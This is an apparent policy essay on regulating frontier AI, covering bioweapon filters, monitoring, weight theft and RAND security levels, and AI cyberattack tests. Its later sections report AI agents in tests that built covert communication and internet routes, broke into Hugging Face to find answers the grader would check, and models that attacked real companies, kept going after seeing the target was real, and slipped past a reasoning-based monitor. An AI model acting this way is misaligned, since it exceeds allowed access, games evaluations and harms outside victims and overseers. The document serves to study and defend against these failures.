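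If nine in ten of the researchers in the example got verified, Tarn's wrongful refusals would fall from 100,000 to about 10,000 a year, while unverified attackers would face the same filter as before. But being a scientist does not guarantee good intentions. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own case studies of misuse involved scientists. The Tom's Guide headline, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, leaves the purpose of the research less certain. So verified users still need some limits. Tarn might help Ines grow a weakened virus but refuse to help anyone make a virus spread more easily.

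A regulator could audit a sample of approvals and submit fake applications to see whether the developer catches them. It could also set a deadline for decisions, since an approval that takes six months is of little use to the applicant.

### Monitoring accounts and reporting attempts

A filter usually checks one exchange at a time, but Wintermute and colleagues expect harmful projects to take many exchanges, with laboratory work in between. A developer that reviews an account's history can notice a worrying pattern in questions that each seem innocent, and then investigate or close the account.

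Monitoring requires the developer to keep records of what customers ask, which many businesses dislike. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began to introduce a solution that stores the records in cloud systems the customer controls. By default, the customer's own staff carry out any human review. This could work well for a bank with one rogue employee, but it is a poor check if the people running the organisation are misusing the model. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no records kept. A law that requires monitoring would need to specify how long to keep the records and who must review them. Inspectors could test compliance by opening accounts, behaving suspiciously and timing the developer's response.

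A developer that closes an account protects only its own model, since the customer can move to a competitor. Reporting serious attempts at misuse to the authorities would help. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Its definition covers stolen weights, actual harm and models that escape control or deceive their developers, but not a user who tries and fails to get help with a weapon. Anthropic proposes channels for sharing intelligence about such cases, with legal protection for companies that use them.

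A duty to report failed attempts would need a high threshold. A service with 100 million exchanges a day and a refusal rate of 0.05% would block 50,000 exchanges a day, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Developers should have to report only cases that a trained reviewer considers serious.

### Requiring a result or a method

Legislators could require a result, such as a filter that withstands 1,000 hours of attack by experts, or a method, such as using classifiers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains both. For models that could help people with basic training make biological weapons, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises specific measures, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, exemptions for trusted users and rewards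 for people who find flaws.

A law that requires a result rather than a particular method lets developers look for cheaper ways to achieve it. If a law in early 2025 had required separate filters for questions and answers, Anthropic would have had to keep a design that cost nearly 30 times as much as its replacement. Requiring a method also tempts companies to install a weak version of it.

But whether a design passes can depend on which attacks the rule counts. Anthropic's latest design would fail a rule that allowed no high-risk failures in 1,000 hours, because attackers found one after 30 hours, but it would pass a rule that counted only attacks that worked on all eight questions. Developers would also have a reason to hire mediocre testers, so a regulator should choose the testers or at least approve them.

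A required result can also encourage excessive blocking. Tarn could pass any test of resistance by refusing every biology question, as Fable 5 nearly did at its launch. A sensible rule would therefore also limit wrongful refusals, but checking that limit takes a large sample. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a program that screens AI-written plans for genetic engineering, reports that the program refused none of 288 legitimate plans. At the usual 95% confidence level, the refusal rate could still be as high as 1.03%, so 288 plans are slightly too few to show that it is below 1%.

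The same arithmetic applies to dangerous requests. To show with 95% confidence that Tarn's filter stops at least 99% of them, a tester would need to make 299 and have every one blocked. That is feasible, but it would establish the rate only for attacks like those in the test, and real attackers invent new ones.

Requiring specific results therefore works best for filters, provided that regulators update the tests often. For monitoring and reporting, requiring a specific method is more practical. Attempts to make biological weapons are so rare that a developer with excellent monitoring and one with none might both go years without a known case.

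### Open-weight models

Most of these duties depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so they stop working once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. A published model keeps its trained refusals, but O'Brien and colleagues report that a little further training can usually remove them, and that several hundred training steps or fewer have undone existing attempts to prevent this.

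Data filtering is more durable because there is less knowledge in the model to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models hazardous biology by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. The models still did poorly on questions about hazardous biology. Other defences had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

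This is the best evidence so far that an open-weight model can keep a safeguard, but no combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. The training attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent for that long. An attacker could afford much more training, although the same attack on a frontier model would cost far more.

A legislature could forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model that passes a threshold of biological ability. This would be effective for the models it covered, but it would deprive outside researchers of models they can study and adapt, and leave control of the technology with fewer companies. A milder rule would require developers to attack their own model before release, including by training it further, and to publish the weights only if the model stayed below the threshold. This would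 permit the release of weaker models and reward developers for filtering their data, but a developer could not take the weights back if someone later found a better attack.

Neither rule would bind developers in other countries. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. If that is still true, safeguards on closed models mainly delay public access to a dangerous ability. The delay would be much more useful if governments used it to strengthen defences that work no matter which model an attacker has.

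### Screening DNA orders

One defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and, if it finds a match, checks the customer before shipping. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, treats this screening as the link between protections on AI models and the physical production of DNA.

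This duty would fall on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. It would work against attackers who use an open-weight model, a stolen one or none. Ines would probably notice it too, because her influenza sequences would produce a match. But a supplier can confirm that she works at a university more easily than a filter can infer her intentions from a question. Inspectors could check compliance by placing test orders.

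In the United States, DNA synthesis screening was largely voluntary in mid-2026. Under a 2024 White House framework, recipients of federal research money were to buy from companies that screen, but a May 2025 executive order called for officials to revise or replace the framework. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic urged governments to make screening compulsory for both DNA suppliers and manufacturers of benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Anthropic has an interest in placing duties on other industries, but the proposal has merit.

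Screening cannot stop someone who obtains a pathogen from nature or a laboratory freezer, and a national law does not bind foreign suppliers. AI may also make screening easier to evade. The models that attempted an ABC-Bench task testing this ability outscored the median human expert, although Mythos 5.1 could not reliably get past suppliers' checks in Anthropic's own test. Safeguards on models can therefore help protect screening, at least against attackers who rely on a closed model.

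## Protecting models from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw or correct the stolen copy. If the thief posts the weights online, the model in effect becomes open-weight.

In a less serious breach in the spring of 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no filter blocking biology answers. Anthropic was able to contain the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it because nobody had taken the weights.

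Theft also saves the thief nearly all the cost of building a model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. By then at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked permanently, and RAND cited cases at Meta and the French company Mistral.

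### RAND's attackers and security levels

For that report, RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal or copy a model's weights, in nine groups. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems.

| Group | Number | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws the target has not patched; reported flaws without a full patch; a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a "zero-day"); a large stock of zero-days |
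| Misusing logins | 4 | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; finding exposed credentials; using limited access to gain more |
| Breaking the access controls | 4 | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate back doors; coding errors; secret material that undermines a protocol |
| Going around the access controls | 3 | Wrong settings; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; sabotaged machine-learning components; prompts that make a system run code; reconstructing a model from its responses; distillation |
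| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching into an isolated network; reading signals that equipment gives off; wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | Reaching the machines; planting devices; reaching devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; breaking into protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Suppliers | 3 | Equipment and services; outside code; vendors who hold information |
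| People | 5 | Bribery; extortion; planting a job candidate; leverage over the organisation; access the organisation has approved |

Some of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 methods, however, are probably feasible only for states and similarly capable attackers. A developer has to defend against each method separately, because even one with excellent encryption can have its model stolen through a forgotten copy on a researcher's server.

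RAND also sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The resources in the table come from RAND's definitions, as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Their resources | Examples of added measures |
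|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; regular software updates; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; software that lets staff use the weights but resists copying; two independent layers of security |
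| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of the weights even during use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

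The limits on outgoing data rely on the file's size. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that weights fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the phone. Suppose the weights of Tarn, the hypothetical developer, fill two terabytes. If the computers that hold them can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to copy the file over that connection.

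But Tarn also has to send answers to its customers. If it handles 100 million exchanges a day at four kilobytes each, the limit must allow 400 gigabytes a day, enough to carry the whole file in five days. A thief who hid the copying in a tenth of that traffic would need 50 days. On these numbers, a limit gives much more protection to a model used only by Tarn's staff than to one with millions of customers. Some of RAND's specialists thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

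The security levels are based on expert judgement, and the specialists disagreed most about the top ones. Some believed that SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The definitions also describe single operations, and a system that stops 95% of attempts would still have a 64% chance of losing its weights if it faced 20 independent attempts.

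### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible with help from security engineers at frontier developers. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026.

The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Computers may work directly with the weights only in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights in even if every other defence fails, and staff must carry any larger transfer on encrypted storage devices. The rooms are shielded against stray radio signals and generally have no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking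 doors, and at least two authorised people must always be present.

Thiergart and colleagues start with buildings, hardware and staff because a developer cannot add these at short notice. A chip's security features take years to develop, and a developer that wants to influence them has to approach the manufacturer during the chip's design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, so they don't meet the draft's requirement that a chip protect itself even if the rest of the machine is compromised. Vetting staff also takes time, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can do it well enough without government help.

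The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It mainly has in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be highly valuable to a rival state. That date may be too late, since Anthropic considers it plausible in its safety roadmap that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The Task Force itself predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research does.

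The isolated network is for training, research and internal use, which leaves open how a developer would serve customers. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) asked whether that would be possible at SL5 at all. Training one model across several sites may also be infeasible if large data transfers have to go by van. For now, SL5 is a more realistic aim for an unreleased model than for one that earns its developer's revenue.

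### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A rival might also want to know how a developer built its model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Because of such improvements, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

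Weights are a large file stored in a few known places, but an insight might be a few lines of code, a slide or a researcher's remark at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, six of them new to this problem, including reading over someone's shoulder and drawing a researcher into conversation. The 20 experts they consulted were most concerned about human sources, especially employees who accidentally give away secrets.

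The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels that parallel those for weights. At the second, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. The third adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments, and staff face measures that include travel restrictions and living quarters on site. The first two levels impose little burden, but the last two would change how a research company operates, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different fields.

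The two kinds of theft also help different thieves. Stolen weights give a criminal group a working model at once, whereas a stolen training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A well-equipped state could use the method in every model it built afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and a secrecy rule would sacrifice benefits of open publication. A law aimed at terrorists and criminals should therefore put protecting weights first and require no more than the cheaper precautions for ideas.

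### What developers have achieved so far

Public estimates of developers' security come mostly from outsiders' judgement or from the companies themselves. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 but offers no evidence for that overall rating. It notes that Anthropic has adopted one SL4 measure, which blocks any program not on an approved list. Anthropic has also partly adopted a second, limiting outgoing data through its network settings, while SL4 calls for limits built into the hardware.

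Anthropic has published more about its security than most developers. When it introduced security measures in May 2025, it said they were meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers and included two-person approval for sensitive actions. Its current roadmap describes the aim as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company also plans a major hardening of its internal systems by July 2027, which suggests that it sees much left to do.

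According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the highest security level in Google DeepMind's plans was SL4, which they called for only once AI could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

Recent lapses give reason for caution about the higher estimates. Besides the contractors' breach, Anthropic accidentally published source code for its Claude Code product in March 2026, and a badly configured website revealed Mythos Preview early. Neither mistake exposed weights, but SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and the contractors were a kind of insider. Without an independent audit, outsiders can reasonably conclude only that the leading companies are somewhere near SL3 and that none is known to have reached SL4.

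### Bringing Tarn up to SL3

Suppose Tarn is at SL2 and a law gives it a year to reach SL3. Tarn would begin by finding every copy of its weights and moving them to a few closely watched systems. If 300 employees can read the weights directly, Tarn might cut that to 30 and give the others a program that lets them run experiments without copying the weights. Any export would need a second person's approval. Tarn would also have to watch for suspicious behaviour among its staff, check its suppliers' security and pay an elite outside team to try to steal the model.

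RAND's specialists disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Because there is little evidence to settle the dispute, it would be better for the law to require Tarn to justify each person's access than to fix a number.

An auditor could test much of this directly by comparing the list of authorised people with the login records, checking ten past exports for the second approval, and asking an engineer to try to copy a file alone. She could also place a dummy file of the same size beside the weights and hire a team to try to steal it. Ten professionals with $1 million and a few months would roughly match the outside attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. Their failure would be good evidence that the weights are secure against such attackers, but not proof, since real attackers might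 know of a flaw that the testers didn't.

The auditor would need an agreed standard, because RAND describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. One may be in development, as NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" for a July workshop. NIST has also drafted guidance on securing AI data centres, which could be included in federal purchasing rules, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

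SL4 would be a much bigger undertaking. Tarn would have to build security into hardware, probably change how its data centres are set up, and give its security team the power to overrule other departments. A realistic simulated attack would take 100 specialists, a year and tools that only states have, such as the ability to intercept communications. Only a government agency could therefore run one, though a private auditor could check that the measures were in place.

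### What the protection would cost

The figures here are invented to show how the costs compare. Suppose SL3 costs Tarn $35 million a year for security staff, testing and equipment, and slows research by 2.5%. If Tarn has 600 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, the slowdown costs $15 million, for a total of $50 million, or 2.5% of Tarn's revenue. Moving to SL4 adds $200 million a year, made up of $125 million for staff and rebuilt data centres and $75 million from slowing research by another 12.5%.

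If each step lowers the yearly chance of theft by three percentage points, SL3 would break even if one in 7,800 of the thefts it prevented would have led to the $13 trillion disaster in the earlier example. The step to SL4 would break even at one in 1,950.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks because the extra thieves that SL4 stops are mostly states, which have their own biologists and would risk infecting their own citizens if they started a pandemic. The case for SL4 therefore depends more on what a hostile state could do with a stolen model in cyberattacks or a military contest, and on the chance that the state would lose control of its copy.

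Lost research productivity is the least certain of these numbers. Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments typical of US government secrecy programmes would be prohibitively costly for AI companies. Anthropic has tried to measure the productivity loss by running some of its work in prototype isolated environments. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its October update gives no figure for the loss.

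Tarn would have little reason to pay for SL4 voluntarily. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, explains that each extra layer of security costs a company much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public. This supports public funding as much as it supports a legal duty. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, vetting and buildings that SL5 requires.

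### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

Sceptics can point out that spies and hackers have broken into American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which had much stronger reasons for secrecy than a software company. RAND agrees that off-the-shelf products could not defend a developer's internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

That is a good objection to a law that requires SL5 now, but a weak one to a law that requires SL3 or SL4. RAND estimates that the most capable states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. To steal a model from a developer at SL4, a state would have to use one of its top-priority operations, which it may prefer to use elsewhere. SL3 would still stop most criminals, who might sell a stolen model to anyone.

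A more serious problem is that RAND defined its attackers in 2024 by their headcount and budget, and AI models now do some of the work those people did. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A gang with $1 million may now be able to do what once required a state agency. A law that names SL3 should therefore tie it to a current estimate of what such a gang can do, which a regulator would have to update often.

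### Open-weight models and distillation

Stealing a model is pointless if an equally capable one is free to download. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, as O'Brien and colleagues' sources estimated, guarding a given model prevents misuse for at most a year. Protection remains useful, however, because the developer keeps producing better models. Tarn might have a new model that nobody else can match and three old ones that open-weight models have overtaken. The strictest duties should apply to the new model and lapse as others catch up. Weaker protection might be enough for the old ones.

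Thiergart gives another reason to maintain security even if China catches up. A rival that breaks in can also damage a model or its training data, and two countries with nearly equal capabilities would have more reason to sabotage each other. This supports guarding a developer's systems, but it concerns national rivalry more than the terrorist attacks that most frontier AI laws are meant to address.

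Distillation is a way to copy a model without stealing the file that contains its weights. A company sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The copy is usually imperfect, but making it requires only an account. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors and recommends limiting how many questions each account can ask. A rival can easily evade that limit by using many accounts. For example, ten billion tokens of answers at $10 per million would cost $100,000. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that is $100 each, which looks like ordinary use.

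In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They have a point, since developers everywhere use distillation and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

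Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success with far less computing power at least partly to distillation and other algorithmic innovations, which gives some support to the second view.

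For biosecurity, distillation is probably less dangerous than theft of the weights. A filter that blocks dangerous biology answers also keeps them out of the copy's training data, whereas stolen weights retain all of the model's capabilities. But a distilled model may still be good at programming or general science, and its new owner decides what safeguards it has. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, so a law meant to prevent it would need a separate duty, such as requiring developers to verify their largest customers and share information about groups of accounts that behave alike.

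## Preventing models from carrying out cyberattacks

Even perfect security for a model's weights does not stop the model from breaking into other people's computers. A criminal or a spy may use it to attack someone, or it may enter an outside system without being told to while working on a task its developer gave it. Filters, account monitoring and identity checks address misuse by customers, but not break-ins by a model that the developer is testing with its safeguards switched off. Evidence on both dangers improved a great deal in 2026.

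### The UK network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how far models get when attacking simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed.

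Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take control of the research department's computers without human help. The success counts below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

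| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve attempts succeeded, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

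Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a customer could get them to do. The computers ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and a real security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a mistake in the setup let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

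Irregular, a firm that tests models for developers, tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. The models can evidently compromise a well-designed network that nobody is monitoring, but neither result shows that they could defeat an alert defender.

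Even so, the $1,000 budget of an amateur attacker on RAND's scale would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The amateur would still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Attackers are already using the weaker models. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers relied largely on cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Stricter duties on frontier developers might have reduced illegal reselling but would have done little to stop attackers from using open models.

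### Breaches during developers' tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with exercises in which it has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, usually with its safeguards switched off. During such tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an exercise of 898 tasks that the company was running. Most of the problems came from a model meant only for internal research. Its agents, the many copies working on separate tasks, were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other, but they could use an internal service for installing software. Agents in earlier training runs had turned that service into a message board and a route to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders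 who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant it was, so staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had restored both the message board and their internet access.

The agents then went looking for the exercise's answers. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, then ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Most agents already had the right answers but expected the grading program to check how they had found them as well. OpenAI's version did not, so the effort gained them nothing.

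Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, SiliconANGLE reported, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, after agents had also attacked OpenAI's network. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and, on 21 July, publicly disclosed its involvement.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident that the search had missed. In all four, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises.

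| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
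| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Continued, repeatedly describing the setting as a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Searched about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the search began. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations it knew about at the time. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

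Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it had changed its mind by September. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

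Meta disclosed its breach on 5 August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. The news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and its rules for authorising reduced safeguards.

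Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems, three of them according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more than Meta, so their cases are a better guide to which duties would help.

### Containing tests and internal models

Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A law could require isolation and proof of it. Before each exercise, a program inside the test environment would try to reach the internet, and the exercise would start only if every attempt failed. This simple check would have kept Opus 4.7 from reaching the company it attacked. The requirement should also cover contractors, since one of them, Irregular, was involved in both Anthropic's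 and Meta's breaches.

Isolation is harder when a test needs some connection. OpenAI had checked its environment, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the one service it had left available. Other tests give the model internet access on purpose. In AISI's testing with such access, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this incident from the misconfigured tests. A developer or institute that runs tests with internet access needs a way other than isolation to stop the model.

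Monitoring is the obvious way to prevent models from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI staff had already seen warning signs in May. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A law could adopt a similar rule, and an inspector could test compliance by staging an incident and checking whether the run stops.

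Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. A law should therefore not accept a monitoring system that depends on the model's own explanation of its actions.

A duty that begins when a developer releases a model would not have covered the OpenAI breach, because the main model involved was never meant for release. Lawmakers could instead require developers to use the same safeguards for internal work as for customers. In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Developers would still need exemptions to test a model's full ability. Those tests are the riskiest, so they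 should have the strictest isolation.

These limits are costly. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and reported significant costs and delays to its research. Checking a test environment for an open connection costs far less, which is a good reason for a law to start there.

### Telling victims and authorities

Anthropic notified the affected organisations within three days of identifying the first three incidents. But the earliest of those had happened in April, and the fourth incident in January. A notification deadline that starts when the developer discovers a breach does little for victims if the developer doesn't look for breaches. Lawmakers should pair the duty to notify with a duty to review the records of every hacking test soon after it ends. Victims need to know quickly because they may have to replace stolen passwords and check for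 damage.

Authorities also need to be told about a breach, because they could then tell other developers to check their own tests at once, without publishing the victim's name. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had gone public, and it found breaches that were months old. Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's July post mentions notifying a government agency.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites installed the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according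 to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

A criminal could have asked the same models to examine the same code. A filter that blocked the request would have stopped the criminal, but also the researchers who got the flaws fixed. Vaccine researchers present a similar problem because their questions look like an attacker's, but a software flaw can be repaired. When defenders find a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it on computers whose owners install the fix, so giving defenders a head start is worth more in cybersecurity than in biology.

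To keep that head start, security researchers use coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, and nobody publishes the details until the maintainers have prepared a fix. A law could require developers to do the same with flaws their models discover. OpenAI did this in July, when it told the company JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Coordinated disclosure can fail because anyone who learns of a flaw before it is fixed might reveal it, as the leak in the PHP case shows.

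The number of flaws is another difficulty. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update and that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A small group of volunteers could not cope with reports on that scale. Developers should therefore have to confirm that a flaw is real before they report it, and ideally supply a proposed fix.

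### Restricting or widening access

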